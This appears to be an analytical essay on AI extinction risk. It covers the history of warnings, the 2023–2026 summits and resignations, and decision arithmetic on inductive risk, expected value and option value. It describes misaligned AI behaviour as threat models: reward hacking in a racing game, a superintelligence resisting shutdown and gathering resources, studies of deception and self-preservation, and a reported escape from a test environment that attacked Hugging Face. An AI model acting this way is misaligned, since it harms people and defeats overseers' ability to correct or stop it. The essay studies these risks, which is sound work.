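# Discussing AI Extinction Risk Now or Waiting for More Evidence

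## What the dispute is about and how it reached the public

The debate over AI extinction risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity, and what people should do while the evidence is incomplete. Some researchers think experts and the public must discuss the danger now, because conclusive evidence might arrive too late to use. Others answer that early alarm is itself harmful, or that responding late to a real danger would do less harm than responding wrongly to an imaginary one. People who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about what to do, because much of the dispute is about how much evidence a decision needs and who should provide it.

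### The argument and its terms

Several AI companies want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. They might get there partly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it even faster. Nobody has a reliable method for making sure that such a system pursues the aims its developers intended. Researchers call this failure misalignment, and they have seen it in weak systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a program that was rewarded for points in a racing game and learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. This does no harm in a game, but a system much more capable than people, with a similarly wrong aim, would have reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, because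 both help with nearly any aim. People who tried to correct it would be in its way and weaker than it, so it could cause human extinction without hating humans. Extinction could also result from human malice, if someone used a powerful AI system to make, say, a biological weapon that they could never have made alone.

Critics dispute every step of the argument. The Brookings writers say that AI systems are tools with no purposes of their own, and in 2025 they thought superintelligence was remote. They conceded, though, that a badly specified task could go seriously wrong if the system was capable enough.

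Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which humanity survives but its prospects are severely and permanently reduced, such as a lasting loss of control to AI. The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people use it loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* found that some mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both say 10% may mean different events over different periods. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, puts the figure at 10% to 20% and has also said that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

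*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures by acting early, or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its mandate excludes policy recommendations, so it does not propose a way to resolve the dilemma.

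In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties considered necessary in threat models for an AI system to escape human control. They graded the evidence "weakly plausible" overall and for six of the eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Studies of autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help) contradicted one another, and those of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running) leaned against models having it. The grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The experiments do point towards danger, but none of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over to the real world. The systems studied date from mid-2025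 at the latest, which is old for this field. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to actively gather better evidence, and they warn against both dismissal and short-term alarm.

### Four meanings of "acting"

Acting on the risk involves at least four separate decisions with very different drawbacks, though people on both sides talk about it as one. Discussing the risk takes attention and may cause some public fear. Researching it takes money and skilled people away from other work. Requiring companies to disclose what they know and submit their systems to tests burdens the companies, and it needs a regulator able to interpret the results. Slowing or banning development delays or forgoes the technology's benefits, including medicines, and may let whoever ignores the rule take the lead.

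An argument for waiting on one of these need not hold for another. The loss of large benefits is a serious objection to a ban, but it has no bearing on whether a parliament should hold a hearing. Fear of public panic counts against loud warnings but hardly affects the case for laboratory research. A risk can also deserve discussion and a research budget without deserving a moratorium. The Brookings writers made a similar distinction in 2025. They wanted policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, and they wanted research on misalignment to continue. One can accept that distinction and still reject their forecast, which has dated badly. They saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, but by September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described "breathtaking leaps" in the ability of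 frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to speed up that research.

"Wait for more evidence" is also ambiguous because both sides say it, and its meaning depends on what the speaker wants to stop in the meantime. Opponents of regulation mean that governments should not restrict AI until someone shows that it is dangerous. People who fear extinction mean that companies should not build superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, was also asking for a wait when it published an open letter in March 2023 urging laboratories to pause their giant AI experiments. Bengio and colleagues word the evidence dilemma so that intervention is the act and further development is the background, but training a more powerful model could as easily be described as the act. Dario Amodei, the chief executive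 of the AI company Anthropic, described the drawbacks of both never building the technology and building it too fast in a September 2026 essay, which AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He argued that never building it deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless".

### Early warnings

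The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, described a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers quote that proviso as a warning, but Good opened the same paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by writing that human survival depended on building the machine early. He saw at least as much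 danger in delaying the machine as in building it.

AI researchers as a profession took up the question in 2008, when the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, chosen partly because molecular biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these fears suggested outreach to explain to people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were. It also saw value in research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The panel was less willing to wait for evidence about the criminal use of AI. The chairs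 knew of no case so far, but the panel shared a sense that researchers should work on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

The panel's members were calm about loss of control partly because progress in the field was slow enough that AI scientists found it a little disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, according to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear, using neural networks that many researchers had given up on.

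That change coincided with the first wider debate. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, warned of systems that might out-invent human researchers and develop weapons people could not understand. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, with its well-known case of a machine that consumes the world's resources to make paper clips. In November 2015, Khatchadourian (2015) asked in the New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* whether AI would bring utopia or destruction. The sceptics' best-remembered reply also dates from 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng reputedly compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

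### From one sentence to the Paris summit

The audience grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called the mitigation of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center wanted to "open up discussion" and to let experts who took the danger seriously see how many others did. The statement therefore belongs with the least demanding of the four kinds of acting, and it commits nobody to a particular law. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. Meta's leaders did not. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was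 "not too early" to set up guardrails and institutions, and pointed out that the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19.

The warning immediately met with suspicion, as such warnings have ever since. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy, and the journal Nature complained in an editorial that talk of doomsday drew attention away from present harms.

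Governments responded in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration does not use the word "extinction", but it names "issues of control".

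Fifteen months later, the mood had changed. France hosted the February 2025 summit in Paris under a new name, the AI Action Summit, and with a new emphasis on investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, recounts in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and that companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city. He also cites a Times report that the United States had demanded a final text with no reference to existential risk. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) commends Bletchley and mentions safety, but not extinction, catastrophic harm or loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain complained, among other things,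 that the text did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats and towards common concerns such as human rights and the future of work. Ó hÉigeartaigh was plainly disappointed and attributed the change to political realignment after the American election. He mentioned no new finding that the risk was smaller than people at Bletchley had thought.

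### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, another of the company's safety researchers, had written in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

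Little of this was new, but it reached a much larger audience than similar warnings had. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares that with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly one million in two days for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. One explanation he offers is that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so the warning reached people already angry with the industry. The other is that it may have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence of whether Coxon was right. The July incident in which OpenAI's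 models broke out of a test environment and attacked the code-sharing site Hugging Face had also made the public more receptive.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development. On 12 September Amodei himself called for a slower pace.

Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon had produced no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a danger, and had proposed no legislation. The objection is fair if one reads the post as proof that AI will kill people. But the post's main factual claim was about what the builders of AI believe, and the replies from Hubinger and Marks are evidence for that claim, though only from a few people at one company. Other critics saw the post, which came weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, as marketing.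 Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That answers the charge against him, but colleagues who stayed may still gain from a higher valuation.

People understood the numbers differently. Axios explained that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The claim is often conditional as well. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected a permanent loss of control if people built superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also noted that the Anthropic researchers were not describing an imminent attack by existing models. Many outsiders still heard a safety alarm. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport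 took Hubinger's sentence as something close to a threat by the company to kill billions of people. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to fix it.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because accident rates for airliners come from a long record of flights, while Hubinger's figure comes from his judgement. But an uncertain estimate of 10% is no more reassuring than a firm one, since the true figure could just as easily be higher. The outsiders had also noticed that an aircraft maker has to show its plane is safe before anyone boards, and passengers don't have to prove that it will crash. Talk of p(doom) tends to leave out this burden of proof.

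## How the cost of being wrong sets the evidence needed

People want more evidence that an aircraft is safe than that a belt buckle is sound, because a mistake about the aircraft can kill everyone on board. Philosophers of science call the general form of this idea the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and the argument says that the amount of evidence we should demand depends on the consequences of that error. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk?* traces the term to Carl Hempel, but the version of the argument philosophers usually discuss comes from an essay by Richard Rudner.

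### The drug and the belt buckle

Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be. A tester should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison, but can accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect where there is none. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone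 there had consciously asked the question in that form.

Critics answered that a scientist's job is to state the probability and let somebody else decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956) held that scientists, as scientists, neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and the scientist still has to judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Even if Jeffrey was right about scientists, a government setting AI policy has to do more than state a probability, since it will either fund the research or not.

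Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), developed the argument for the science that governments use. She compared emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack, with criminal courts, which accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Both standards are reasonable because the more serious mistake is different in each. Douglas pointed out that ordinary people are also legally expected to think about the consequences of error, which is why there are charges of reckless driving and reckless endangerment.

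Her main example is a study completed in 1978, in which researchers fed rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours in slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Reading too many doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is, while reading too many as cancerous leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-reading in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Researchers who have to decide whether an AI model's odd behaviour counts as deception are in much the same position.

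None of this makes a frightening hypothesis more likely. Douglas insists that values are not evidence and only help determine how much evidence is enough.

### Challenger and the airliners

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, applied the argument to AI in reply to Nature's editorial against talk of doomsday. They argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They objected that Nature had ruled out the danger without anything like the evidence needed, but took no side on whether AI threatens humanity.

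They illustrate the rule with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in the cold. The day before the launch, they argued for hours for a delay. Their managers agreed at first but overruled them after NASA officials objected, one of them saying he was appalled.

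In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, so the engineers were about right. Officials had also concluded that damaged seals were harmless because earlier flights with them had returned safely. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. The argument that AI must be safe because no model has caused a catastrophe yet has the same problem, since it holds only if there is a reason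 to expect a more capable model to behave like the earlier ones.

Price and Connelly acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed what they were worried about, whereas nobody had yet built the AI system that researchers feared. NASA also had an institution for hearing such warnings, though it failed, and in 2023 Price and Connelly could find no equivalent for AI.

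Price and Connelly used commercial aviation to estimate an acceptable level of risk. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price and Connelly offer that rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species.

The airline benchmark is a crude guide for AI because it is a rate per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent, which could be a training run, a new model or the whole transition to superintelligence. The benchmark also describes what airlines have achieved and wasn't set by comparing the danger of AI with its benefits. The economist Charles Jones did make that comparison in a set of slides. Jones (2025) estimated what one-time chance of killing everyone people might accept in exchange for much faster growth, and got answers from 2% or less to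 33%, depending on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. The figures range from 1 in 10 million for the airline benchmark to 1 in 3 for Jones's highest estimate, so there is no agreed standard of safety to apply.

### When a measure is worth its cost

A threshold for ignoring a risk doesn't tell anyone what to do about a risk above it. That takes four quantities. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of the risk that a measure would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. If the danger is real, the measure saves rL on average and costs C. If it is a false alarm, the measure still costs C and saves nothing. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

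p(rL − C) − (1 − p)C = prL − C

so the measure is worth its cost when p × r × L exceeds C. Dividing both sides by rL gives a break-even probability, C/(rL), above which one should act. This is Rudner's point as arithmetic. When a measure is cheap and the loss is enormous, a small probability is enough.

If L is the 8 billion people now alive and p is 1%, a measure that removes 1% of the risk would save an expected 0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 800,000 lives. If p is 1 in 10 million, the same measure would save an expected 8 lives. American agencies commonly value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so saving 8 lives would be worth about $80 million. That might pay for a modest research programme, but it certainly wouldn't justify stopping an industry.

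The four kinds of action (discussion, research, compulsory disclosure and testing, and slowing or banning development) have very different break-even points. The costs and shares in this table are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the break-even point varies. Money is converted to lives at $10 million per life.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Assumed share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
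|---|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | $100 million (10 lives) | 0.001% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Research programme | $10 billion (1,000 lives) | 1% | 1 in 80,000 |
| Compulsory disclosure and testing | $100 billion (10,000 lives) | 1% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Long halt to development | 10 million lives, mostly through delayed medicines | 10% | 1 in 80 |

On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should support the first three measures and oppose the halt, while someone who puts it at 10% should support all four. The threshold for the halt is also the most sensitive to changes in the assumptions. It would fall to 1 in 400 if the halt removed half of the risk, and rise to 1 in 8 if the halt removed a tenth of the risk and the delay led to 100 million deaths.

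The break-even probability also depends on how many lives the money could save elsewhere. If the $10 billion for research would otherwise have gone to health programmes that save a life for every $5,000, it would have saved 2 million people, and the break-even probability for research would be 1 in 40. That is a good reason not to fund AI safety out of the vaccine budget, but a weaker reason not to fund it with money that would otherwise have saved few lives.

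Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, made a more careful calculation for the United States. They estimated that a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion, and assumed it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme would save 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction, which they defend by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds like this one and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money goes on pandemics, with at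 most about $10 billion for AI, so the result is only indirect support for spending on AI.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considered AI alone. In his baseline case, AI poses a 1% extinction risk within ten years, which spending could halve, and the best amount to spend in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year. If the risk is 0.1% instead, the best amount is zero. He also ran 10 million simulations with risks between zero and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

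The high percentages don't fit the value Jones puts on a life. In the baseline case the spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life, but ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP would cost each American about $134,000. The model apparently counts ten years of spending as if it were one. Jones's minimum is easier to defend. Gilson (2026) reports it as 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that comes to roughly $8,500 a person, which would be worth paying if it lowered the risk by about 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk, and nobody knows whether money can lower it that much.

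### Whether anyone knows the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can reliably estimate p, the probability of extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes, but no earlier events resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can work out the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one forecasting tournament, the estimates of the more worried AI experts and the less worried professional forecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

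A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to trust on extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with confidence that the first was better. In practice, then, scores wouldn't expose a forecaster who said 1% when the true probability was one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

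But someone who declines to name a probability still has to make a decision. A government that refuses to fund the research programme in the table is acting as if p were below 1 in 80,000, and someone who thinks nobody can know p has no grounds for assuming that. Shulman and Thornley say their estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, which one is right matters for the fourth measure but not for the first three. This reply works against someone who says only that the number is unknown, but not against someone with positive reasons to believe the risk is one in a million.

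Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against a halt, where their political argument also applies, and weak against research. They want governments to act, but through policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This test is stricter than p × r × L because it excludes any measure whose only benefit is a lower risk of extinction, however cheap. One reader of the essay asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

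### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying small probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd results. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. The passer-by is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But however small a chance he gives the promise of being true, the stranger can name a number of lives large enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the loss of the wallet.

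Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, raise this kind of objection using the older example of Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. They argue that an infinite loss ends reasoned debate because it outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. They write that anyone who accepted this reasoning about AI should want all AI research stopped immediately, and they suspect that most AI researchers don't want that. They also point out that asteroids could cause human extinction and that governments spend little on preventing this.

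None of this applies when L is 8 billion lives, because the stranger can no longer raise the stakes. At 1 in 10 million the expected saving is eight lives, so the rule justifies spending only what saving eight lives is worth. Low spending on asteroids may be sensible for the same reason. Hinton and Hubinger have given figures of around 10% for AI, which is not a tiny probability. Their estimates may be badly wrong, but that error would be unrelated to Pascal's mugging. A researcher can oppose a halt without thinking the risk negligible, since a halt costs far more than a research grant. Richards and colleagues themselves think some research into improbable extinction events is worthwhile.

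Pascal's mugging can still arise when r, the share of the risk that a measure removes, is tiny. Suppose someone wants $1 million for a project that would remove a billionth of a 10% risk. That would save 0.8 lives on average, worth $8 million, so the rule would favor funding it. But nobody could tell a billionth from zero, and a funder who accepted such claims would have to fund almost anyone who made them. The rule is only useful where there is some evidence, or at least a detailed argument, that the measure would work.

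### Measures that do nothing or make things worse

Some measures might have an r of zero, and others might increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase it. For example, careful companies might obey the restrictions while careless ones, or other countries, go ahead. Safety research can backfire too. Pessimists about extinction have themselves warned against developing technology to deflect asteroids, because people could also use it to send one towards the Earth.

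This is the most serious objection, because a large L makes it stronger. With p at 1%, a measure that raises the risk by a hundredth of its value costs 800,000 lives on average. People who fear extinction therefore have more reason than anyone to check that their proposals would reduce the risk. But r differs between measures, so a convincing case that a national ban would backfire doesn't show that testing would. If the direction is uncertain, r can be averaged over the possible outcomes. For example, a measure with a 60% chance of reducing the risk by 2% and a 40% chance of increasing it by 1% has an average r of 0.8%. The claim that restrictions increase the risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so it is open to the same doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor raise about p.

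The law professor Cass Sunstein made a broader objection to precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein argued that this principle gives no guidance, because regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks, so it forbids all of them. It would forbid both building superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and not building it, which might let people die of diseases it could have cured.

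Sunstein wrote in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend resources on preventing a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism. He rejects precaution that considers only one side's dangers. The p × r × L rule avoids this if people include the deaths from delay in C and subtract any new danger of extinction from r.

It cannot help when nobody can assign a probability at all, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. One response is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible example, Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, give up large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. With AI, maximin may not favor either halting development or continuing it. If a halt could end with a reckless developer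 building superintelligence in secret, then extinction is the worst case under both options.

### Whether the argument needs future generations

Many people who worry about extinction count everyone who might otherwise be born, possibly over millions of years, as well as the 8 billion people alive today. They conclude that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the belief that the risk is high.

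Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk q of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − q)/q. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, and with a risk of 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. If someone removes a share r of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged, the gain is rv, whatever q is. In the p × r × L rule, p is q and L, the value of surviving this century, is v/q, so q cancels out. A pessimist who expects every century to be dangerous must also expect a short future, so there is less to save. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, which is a lot but not astronomical.

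Pessimism about risk counts even more against the astronomical claim if the value of each century grows. If the value rises steadily, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 times the present century's value when the risk is 20%, and 50 times the present century's value when the risk is 0.2%.

Thorstad sees one promising solution, which is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, it is worth three. In his analogy, someone with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but someone who faces the same daily chance all year will almost certainly die whatever they do.

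Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or space settlement would end the danger soon enough. But in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI itself would end it, for instance by bringing civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. Many people who fear superintelligence expect that a safe one would do something like this, so his argument doesn't address their main reason for expecting a long future. It does show that the astronomical version depends on a guess about the distant future as well as on the risk this century.

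If L counts only people now alive, nothing cancels, and doubling the probability doubles the expected saving. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. Rudner's and Douglas's arguments don't involve future generations, and neither does Price and Connelly's comparison of seven astronauts with 8 billion people. Jones's baseline gives future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley attribute about 80% of their programme's benefit to Americans already alive. That share is worth $517 billion, more than the programme's $400 billion cost.

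When a measure requires great sacrifice and the risk is very small, only the lives of people not yet born could make it worthwhile. If p is 1 in 10,000, the halt in the table would, on average, save 80,000 people now alive and lead to the deaths of 10 million. Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to count future lives this way, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and a government that imposed them would lose the support of most of its citizens.

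## What is gained and lost by waiting

The p × r × L rule compares doing something with doing nothing, as if people had to choose once and for all. Often they can put off the choice until they know more. In the 1970s, economists worked out when waiting is worthwhile.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a paper on whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it in the future. A valley might be worth slightly more on average as a reservoir than as wilderness, so a planner who compares only the two averages will build a dam. A planner who waits ten years may learn how much people value the wilderness, and can then decide whether to build. Once the valley is flooded, that information is useless because nobody can restore the wilderness. Leaving the valley alone is therefore worth more than its average value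 as wilderness. The difference is its option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion independently that year. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible projects too often. Neither argument assumes that the planner dislikes risk, so even someone who cares only about the average outcome should count the value of keeping the option open.

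Waiting is worthwhile only when the act is hard to undo and people will learn something useful in the meantime. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, the planner might as well build it now. If nobody would learn anything in ten years, waiting would only lose ten years of electricity. The case for waiting on AI is that nothing is harder to undo than extinction, but that case still fails if nobody learns anything during the wait.

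### A worked example

Suppose that a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being catastrophic, and that building it is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is catastrophic. Waiting reduces the value of a safe system by 1 because its benefits arrive later. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the decision to build now or wait depends on.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
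|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Never build | | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect test, and build if the system passes | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of the dangerous systems | 0.9 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 | 3.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing and build anyway | 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 100 | −1.9 |

Without a test, the best choice is never to build, even though the system is probably safe. With a perfect test, people get nearly all of the benefit and avoid the catastrophe. All of that gain comes from the test, since waiting and then building anyway is worse than building now. The danger is the same and the benefits arrive later. A poor test may not be worth waiting for. If the test that misses half of the dangerous systems also rejected 40% of the safe ones, waiting for it would be worth −0.14, slightly worse than never building the system.

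The calculation so far assumes that nobody can stop a catastrophe once it has begun. If people could instead stop it in time, and without loss, with probability q, building now would be worth 10q − 1. That is better than waiting for the perfect test only if q is above 0.91.

The comparison with the half-reliable test depends on whether people could stop a dangerous system that the test missed. If they couldn't, perhaps because later systems would be more capable, waiting is still worth 3.1, and building now is better if q exceeds 0.41. If they could stop it as easily as a system built today, waiting is worth 3.1 + 5q, and building now is better only if q exceeds 0.82.

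When q is the same now and later, the whole example reduces to one condition. Let d be the share of dangerous systems that the test catches. Waiting beats building now if

d × (1 − q) > 0.09

The left-hand side is the r of the p × r × L rule, the share of the risk that waiting removes. It is small if the test is bad or if people could have fixed the problem anyway. Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about waiting. Someone who thinks people would stop 95% of catastrophes in time should build now, however good the test is, but someone who thinks people would stop half should wait for any test that catches more than 18% of dangerous systems.

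People who would rather make society resilient than restrict AI are in effect assuming a high q. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot, because its developer can withdraw or retrain it. A misaligned superintelligence would have reason to prevent both, so its q could be close to zero, and experience with chatbots is little evidence of what it would be.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

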